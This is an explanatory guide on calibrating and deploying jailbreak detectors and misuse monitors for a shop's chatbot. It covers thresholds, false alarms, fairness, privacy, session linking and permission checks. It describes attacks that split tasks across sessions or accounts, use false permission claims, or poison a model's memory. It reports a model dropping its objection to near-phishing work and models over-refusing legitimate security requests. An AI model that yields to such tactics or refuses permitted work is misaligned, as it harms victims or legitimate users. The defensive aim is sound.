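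A longer window sometimes works better. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that a detector improved when it received all the user's messages so far instead of only the latest. Its false-positive rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. The percentages imply that the test had only 82 harmless conversations, and a 22% false-positive rate is still far too high for a shop. Still, the result is the opposite of what Sheta and colleagues found on their main model, so the shop has to test the window length as well as the threshold.

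### Choosing the threshold

The shop should decide how many false alarms it can tolerate before it looks at recall. Suppose it has 20,000 conversations a month and its staff can read 60 false alarms. The tolerable rate is then 60 in 20,000, or 0.3%. Tehabsim and colleagues write the corresponding threshold as a quantile of the scores of harmless conversations:

τ = Q₁₋α{ s(C) : C is harmless },

where s(C) is the detector's score for conversation C and α is the tolerable rate. In practice, the shop scores 10,000 harmless conversations, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and puts the threshold between the 30th and the 31st. It then measures recall at that threshold on the attacks from its own tests, separately for each attack pattern. If recall is too low, the shop needs a better detector or more reviewers.

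A conversation's score should be its highest score at any turn, because an alarm can go off at any turn. Suppose a detector checks a harmless conversation eight times, and each check has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm. If the checks were independent, about 2.4% of harmless conversations would set off at least one false alarm.

The harmless conversations should be a random sample of the shop's real traffic, but that sample will contain some attacks. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack and the tolerable false-alarm rate is 0.05%, attacks alone could fill the top 0.05% of scores, and the shop would set its threshold too high to catch the other half of them. Staff should read the highest-scoring conversations and remove the attacks before calculating the threshold.

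To test whether the detector can tell attacks from harmless chats, the shop should compare conversations of similar length, as Sheta and colleagues did. To predict the number of false alarms, it has to use the mix of lengths in its real traffic. Suppose the detector flags 0.2% of short harmless chats and 2% of long ones, and 90% of harmless chats are short. The overall false alarm rate is 0.38%, but a sample with equal numbers of short and long chats would give 1.1%.

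The shop should also collect hard negatives, such as customers who haggle over a late delivery or managers who really do train cashiers. Other kinds appear in public chats, where Corll found that his scoring formula's false alarms came from role-play, creative writing with authority figures and ordinary discussion of what AI can do. The shop should measure the false-positive rate on hard negatives separately, because mixing many of them into the random sample would lead it to set the threshold too high for its usual traffic.

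A low tolerable rate requires a large sample. At 0.05%, only 5 of 10,000 harmless conversations lie above the threshold, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.12%. The shop should check the threshold on a second sample that it didn't use to set it. Even with no false alarms, that sample would need about 6,000 conversations to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%.

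### Running the detector silently

Before the detector blocks anything, the shop can run it in shadow mode, as Anthropic did, while the existing filters stay on. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest this is worth doing even after careful calibration. They set the thresholds of two earlier designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic, but the rates on Anthropic's own traffic were 0.073% and 0.038%. The public chats overstated the alarm rate here, whereas the synthetic chats that Sheta and colleagues used had greatly understated it.

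During the silent period, staff read the alarms and label them. To learn about missed attacks, they can read the conversations that scored just below the threshold and estimate recall by running test attacks through the same system. These methods are more useful than reading a random sample of the conversations without an alarm, because so few of those contain attacks. In the example with a million conversations, the detector misses 79 attacks among about 971,000 conversations without an alarm, or one in 12,300. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these conversations would probably find none.

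A silent run doesn't measure how people react to blocked replies. Once the detector starts blocking, honest customers will rephrase their questions and attackers will change their methods, so the shop should expect the alarm rate to shift again.

### Who gets the false alarms

An acceptable average error rate can hide a group of customers whom the detector flags constantly. The shop should calculate these rates separately by language, topic and, where it legitimately has the information, type of customer.

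Language needs particular care. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful messages and harmless ones that resemble them. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

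They also warn that false-positive rates alone can make a detector look fairest in the language where it works worst. A detector that never raises an alarm in Arabic has a false-positive rate of zero there but catches no attacks. The shop therefore needs test attacks in each language its customers use, checked by native speakers.

Guard models can also react to mentions of certain groups of people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. In a smaller sample, two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guard models flagged. These rates are higher than a chatbot operator should expect, because the researchers compared only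 sentences that at least one simpler filter had already flagged, and they purposely filled the smaller sample with cases on which systems disagreed.

Differences in content can explain part of such a gap. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared matching sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Many of the errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. The shop should make both comparisons, because the matched one helps it find the cause and the unmatched one reflects what its customers experience.

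Some people attract suspicion because of their work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to three older language models while defending computer systems in an official competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

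The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 13.7% of the same requests without that statement. The test measured the models' own refusals, but a detector that treats unverified claims as a warning sign could also wrongly flag a shop manager who explains why she is asking.

Operators sometimes accept this kind of error on purpose. Anthropic knew that its first biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 would block many legitimate biology questions, and judged that the possible harm from misuse justified blocking them. A stolen discount code does much less harm, so the shop has less reason to inconvenience one group of customers.

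Small groups also need larger samples than a random draw provides. If 2% of the shop's customers write in Polish, a sample of 10,000 contains about 200 Polish conversations. Even if none of them triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate for Polish conversations could still be as high as 1.5%, five times the shop's limit. The shop would have to collect extra Polish conversations for this check and leave them out of the overall average.

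### Using private conversations

Calibrating the threshold on real traffic requires access to chats that contain names, addresses and order histories. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, must limit the data to what its purpose requires, and may not keep them in identifiable form longer than necessary. A general wish to improve the bot is therefore a weak reason to store every conversation indefinitely.

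Restricted access to customer data also affects the published evidence. Mishra and colleagues estimated false alarms from public chats, not customer logs, and Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their two public collections don't represent every deployment. People rarely ask a general-purpose bot about a cracked kettle, so the shop can use public chats for a first estimate but not to set the final threshold.

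The shop can limit how much private text people read. Software can score every conversation inside the existing system and keep only the score, length, language and topic. Staff then read a limited sample with names and addresses removed. The scoring should happen before this removal, which changes the text and might change the score.

If the shop deletes the text and keeps only the scores, it can still adjust the current detector's threshold, but it can't rescore those conversations with a new version. Keeping a rolling sample of the text and deleting each conversation after a fixed period is a reasonable compromise.

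### When to recalibrate

A change of model can make a threshold unusable. When Sheta and colleagues applied the threshold from their first model to Qwen2.5, the detector flagged between 38.8% and 82.9% of harmless WildChat conversations, depending on the window. The shop should recalibrate whenever it replaces the detector or a model whose internal activity the detector uses. It should also recalibrate when it changes the bot's model or instructions, because different replies lead to different conversations.

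A threshold can become outdated when traffic changes, even if the software stays the same. One set in July may produce too many false alarms during a November sale, when many more customers ask about discounts. The shop can catch this by comparing each week's alarms with the usual number. At 5,000 conversations a week and a 0.3% false-positive rate, it should expect about 15 false alarms, so 40 alarms would be a reason to investigate. The cause may be the sale or a real wave of attacks, so staff should read the new alarms before raising the threshold.

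## Acting on an alarm and linking sessions

When a detector raises an alarm, the shop's bot has to do something at once, usually before anyone has read the conversation. How drastic the response should be depends on how likely the alarm is to be right and on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the detector's precision, h the loss that the response prevents if the alarm is right, and c the cost to a harmless customer if it is wrong. On average, the response does more good than harm if

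ph > (1 − p)c, which means p > c / (c + h).

Suppose an attack would cost the shop $300. If holding a reply for a minute costs an honest customer the equivalent of $1, the hold is worthwhile when more than 0.3% of alarms are real. If wrongly suspending an account costs $200 in annoyance and lost sales, suspension is worthwhile only when more than 40% of alarms are real. In the earlier example with one attack per thousand conversations, about 3% of alarms were real. That justifies holding replies but not suspending accounts, so the shop should save severe responses for alarms that a person has confirmed.

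### What each response does

| Response | What it stops | Cost to a harmless customer | What an adaptive attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The current reply | An unanswered question | This wording failed |
| Answer in general terms | The protected detail | A less useful answer | Little, if the answer sounds natural |
| Ask for clarification | Replies to a misread request | One more message | Which explanation might work |
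| Clear the context | Attacks that rely on earlier turns | Repeating the details | What to paste into the next chat |
| End the conversation | More messages in this chat | Starting again | Roughly how far it is safe to go |
| Limit turns | Long escalations | Interrupted help with long problems | The exact limit |
| Withdraw tools | Refunds and other actions | Waiting for staff to act | Nothing until an action fails |
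| Send to a person | Whatever a trained employee recognises | A longer wait | The chat has attracted attention |
| Restrict the account | More attempts from that account | Possibly losing access to orders | The shop has identified the account |

In the kettle chat, a general answer would work well at the sixth message. The bot could explain that only employees can use the staff discount and offer to check what compensation is available for a late delivery. An innocent customer would lose nothing she was entitled to, and an attacker wouldn't get the code. General answers are less effective against someone who has split a task into parts, because a few such answers may together provide what the attacker needs.

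Asking for clarification helps when a request could plausibly be innocent. But customers may lie if asked about their purpose, so asking for a staff login is safer.

A refusal that names the rule behind it makes the next attempt easier. The shop can word every refusal the same neutral way and add a way to reach a person, but an attacker still learns that the attempt failed, so the shop also needs to limit attempts. At the earlier figure of a 5% chance of success per try, allowing three tries instead of twenty cuts the attacker's overall chance from 64% to about 14%. But someone with seven accounts gets 21 tries, so the limit only works if opening an account takes some effort.

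Refusals can also hinder honest users. *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter from Cisco's threat research group Talos, reports that when the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach in July 2026, its main cloud language model refused to analyse the forensic data.

### Turn limits on Bing Chat

Microsoft set the best-known turn limit in February 2023, when it restricted the chatbot in its Bing search engine to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats could confuse the underlying model, so the limit had little to do with attacks. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Microsoft said most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

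The original limit was a stopgap that Microsoft could loosen as it improved the system, and it began doing so within days. It raised the session limit to six turns, then added a counter so that users could tell when a chat was about to end. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* also describes background changes, including a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. By June 1, the limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

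A five-turn limit would be a weak defence against multi-turn attacks, since many of the attacks in earlier sections needed five user messages or fewer. It would stop the kettle chat one message before the bot reveals the code, but the customer could paste the draft email into a new chat and ask the bot to fill in the blank. The limit would have worked better against the UK customer who haggled for an hour.

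Short limits also push attackers to spread their work over more sessions, which gives a detector that reads one conversation at a time less evidence.

### Ended conversations and blocked users

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end some chats in its consumer apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of its work on model welfare, which concerns whether an AI system's own interests matter morally. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether they do. Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic directs it not to end a chat if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

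After a chat is ended, the user can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing preserves a long conversation that someone values, but it also lets an attacker return to the last successful step with the context intact. A shop that ends chats for security reasons should disable editing in the ended chat and carry the risk score over to the customer's next chat.

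OpenAI's current rules for companies that rent its models include increasingly severe responses. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a milder first step, in which OpenAI holds a reply while it runs more checks and sends nothing if they fail. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it blocks that user's identifier, a stable code that the renting company attaches to each request. If a company's traffic repeatedly reaches high risk levels, OpenAI sends a warning and may cut off the whole company, usually after seven days.

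These checks currently focus on suspicious biology and chemistry requests. They matter to the shop because some attackers want to use its bot as a free general-purpose model. If the shop doesn't send user identifiers, one such attacker could make every customer lose access to the bot. But OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a false alarm can have lasting consequences.

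OpenAI's rules for cybersecurity are more forgiving. The company says in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may occasionally flag legitimate security work. It restricts access temporarily, warns and reviews before restricting an individual user, and lets people appeal before the seven-day period ends. OpenAI asks people who report a mistaken block to include the exact safety message, the time and the request ID. The shop could put a reference number in each block message so staff can find the conversation when a customer complains.

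### Why one conversation may not be enough

The customer who worked out the staff code from three harmless facts could have asked for each fact in a separate chat. Each chat might match an honest customer's word for word, so a detector that reads one conversation at a time couldn't flag her without flagging honest customers too. A better model or a longer context window wouldn't help unless the detector's input included the other chats.

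In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured whether this kind of splitting helps attackers. They divided two harmful tasks, one of them building a phishing kit, into steps and gave the steps to nine models in three ways, over 1,080 runs. An attack counted as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when one message contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came in successive turns and 37.4% when each step went to a new session. Splitting did not meaningfully help against two of the models. Because the study covered only two tasks, its averages are weak evidence about other kinds of harm.

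### Logs that criminals exposed

Criminals already use this method. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analysed prompt logs and other files from people who had used AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some wrote malware, some ran fraud or spam operations, and others searched for software vulnerabilities, though Talos couldn't always tell whether those searching had permission.

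Talos found that many users claimed to own the system they were targeting, or described the work as a security competition or an authorised search for bugs. Others split risky work across several sessions and files. Talos found no elaborate encoding or tricks. In one case, a model objected that a bulk email campaign was close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the operator claimed that the recipients were former users of his site. A fraudster saved a statement in the model's memory that all targets were approved, so it applied to every later session. A shop's bot would have the same weakness if it stored an unverified claim that a customer was a manager.

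Models sometimes refused or asked for proof of permission. One person responded to a refusal by switching to a model without safeguards. Another met resistance only after the model had built the basic attack tool.

The sample is far from representative. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that Talos found the files because their owners had accidentally exposed them online. People that careless may also use cruder methods than those who leave no trace. The logs are good evidence that plain lies and split tasks have worked against real products, but not of how common other methods are. They also can't provide a success rate, because Talos doesn't report how many attempts failed.

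### Keeping a record for each user

The shop can give a detector more evidence by linking a customer's chats. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack spread across separate queries, using multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models generally refused and weak models usually got wrong. A weak model without safeguards split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent each part to a stronger model and combined the answers. Against GPT-5, this raised the share of correct answers from 1.3% to 50.6%, while the best ordinary jailbreak reached 18.7%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, an ordinary jailbreak did slightly better than the split queries, at 67.3% against 65.6%.

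A detector with limited space has to choose which of a user's messages to keep. If it keeps the latest 100, an attacker can push the harmful ones out by sending harmless ones. For example, if 20 of an attacker's 400 messages belong to the harmful task and are spread evenly, the latest 100 would contain about 5 of them. Brown and colleagues instead scored every message and kept up to 30 with the highest scores, so all 20 would remain if they scored higher than nearly all the others. A language model then read the saved messages together and judged the user.

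| Detector | Reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | One message | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on similar attacks | One message | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on similar attacks | A user's most suspicious messages | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | Without the saved messages | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious messages | 0.86 |

The larger model benefited much more from the saved messages. Part of the gain may come from having more evidence per decision, since decisions in the last row are based on up to 400 messages per user. The harmless users in the test sent only fragments of permitted questions on similar subjects, so the results may not carry over to ordinary customers. When attackers mixed in many harmless queries, false alarms rose significantly for every detector Brown and colleagues tried.

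Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist instead of messages. Experts first list the components an attacker would need for each kind of attack. After each session j, a language model reads only the bot's replies and records which components they supplied as a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ. The user's total is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

where ∨ means "or", so a component counts once any session has supplied it. An alarm goes off when the user has a chosen share of the components for one attack. For the staff code, the customer's three chats might give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which combine to (1, 1, 1). Sending hundreds of harmless messages wouldn't remove any of the ones.

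In a test with 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session alone had 96.2% precision but 44.6% recall. A detector that picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions reached 72.0% recall, and Magnet reached 75.0% with a precision of about 95%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from linking the sessions. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's lead over the message-picking detector is about five attacks.

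Magnet can only detect attacks whose components someone has listed. A permanent checklist also raises more false alarms for customers who chat often. If every harmless chat has an independent 2% chance of supplying each of three components, the chance that a customer has all three is about 0.1% after 5 chats but 26% after 50. The shop should let old entries expire, although a patient attacker could wait until they do.

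### Attacks from several accounts

An attacker can avoid a per-user record by opening more accounts. Shops can sometimes link these accounts through a shared payment card, device or internet address. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried linking conversations by their content instead. In their test attack, one model divided a cybersecurity task among several others, which worked in separate conversations and were not given the full objective. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as earlier attacks.

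Their own monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, then converts the conversation into a vector e and assigns it to the group whose average vector c is most similar:

j* = arg maxⱼ ⟨e, cⱼ⟩.

The monitor compares each request with the averages of a few groups of earlier conversations and starts a new group if none is similar enough. This is much faster than comparing the request with every earlier conversation. When a request looks suspicious, or a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

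With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false-positive rates between 2.35% and 3.09%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a 1.47% false-positive rate. At that rate, a shop with 20,000 conversations a month would get about 294 false alarms, almost five times as many as the staff in the earlier example could read.

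Six testers with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that they could scatter an attack across several groups by using different vocabulary for related tasks, so the researchers began searching several nearby groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attack under different IDs.

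A shop can use a simpler version of this idea by searching all accounts for rewordings of refused requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) also recommends monitoring such rewordings as a warning sign. Similarity alone shouldn't trigger a penalty, because hundreds of honest customers might ask for the same compensation in nearly the same words after a courier strike.

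### Privacy, shared accounts and deletion

Every method of linking chats requires the shop to collect more information about its customers and keep it longer. The shop can store less text by keeping only Magnet-style checklists and dates. But if it deletes the conversations behind them, staff can't check whether an alarm was right, and a customer who appeals has no record to cite. The shop should therefore keep flagged chats until someone has reviewed them and the time for an appeal has passed, even if it would normally delete them sooner.

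OpenAI recommends that companies hash a username or email address before sending it as an identifier. Hashing turns the address into a fixed code that doesn't reveal it directly. The code is meant to identify the same person again, so the shop can still connect it to the customer and still needs a deletion policy. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* suggests a session ID, which won't link a visitor's separate sessions. The shop can let guests ask general questions and require a login for anything involving an order.

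A provider that stores less history can end up treating individual requests more strictly. For customers whose data it doesn't retain, OpenAI adds checks that may stop a single suspicious cybersecurity request, sometimes in the middle of a reply.

More than one person may also use the same account. If two family members share a login, a checklist combines what the bot told each of them, and a suspension affects both. Internet addresses are even weaker evidence of who is chatting, because a whole office may share one. Axios reports that some people in the Talos logs appeared to be using compromised company accounts. If the shop suspects that an account has been stolen, it should log out every device and ask the owner to verify their identity before considering a ban.

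### Permission checks outside the model

For refunds, the shop can avoid relying on any of these detectors. The payment software can decide for itself whether to carry out a request from the bot. Let a be the new refund and r the amount the shop has already refunded on the same order. The software pays automatically only if

the order belongs to the logged-in account, and r + a ≤ min($100, price paid).

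The payment software sends anything else to an employee. An attacker can persuade the bot to request $400, but the software never reads the conversation, so persuasion has no effect on it.

The check has to take the account number from the login system, because an attacker could talk the bot into supplying someone else's. Including r prevents a customer from getting $400 on one order through five refunds of $80. She could still spread the refunds over five orders, so the shop also needs a monthly limit per account. Employees who approve larger refunds should see the order and payment records as well as the bot's summary, which the attacker may have influenced.

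OpenAI similarly recommends that models able to take sensitive cybersecurity actions have every proposed action checked against the user's permissions, with a person asked about ambiguous or risky ones and the action blocked if the check isn't available. In November, Anthropic (2026) added a setting to its coding tool Claude Code that denies any action that would otherwise wait for a person's permission. Denying by default is safer when nobody is watching, but it will stop some legitimate work.

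Permission checks can prevent unauthorised payments, changes to strangers' orders and access to private records. They can also protect the staff code if the shop removes it from the bot's instructions and has the checkout verify it against an employee's login. They can't detect a false claim within the permitted limits, such as one for $90 on a kettle that was never broken.

They also can't stop harmful text. If the bot insults a customer, gives dangerous advice or explains how to commit refund fraud, the words themselves cause the harm, and no payment system can reject them. The same applies to promises. In the UK case, the checkout rejected the bot's coupon code, but the owner still had to cancel the order.
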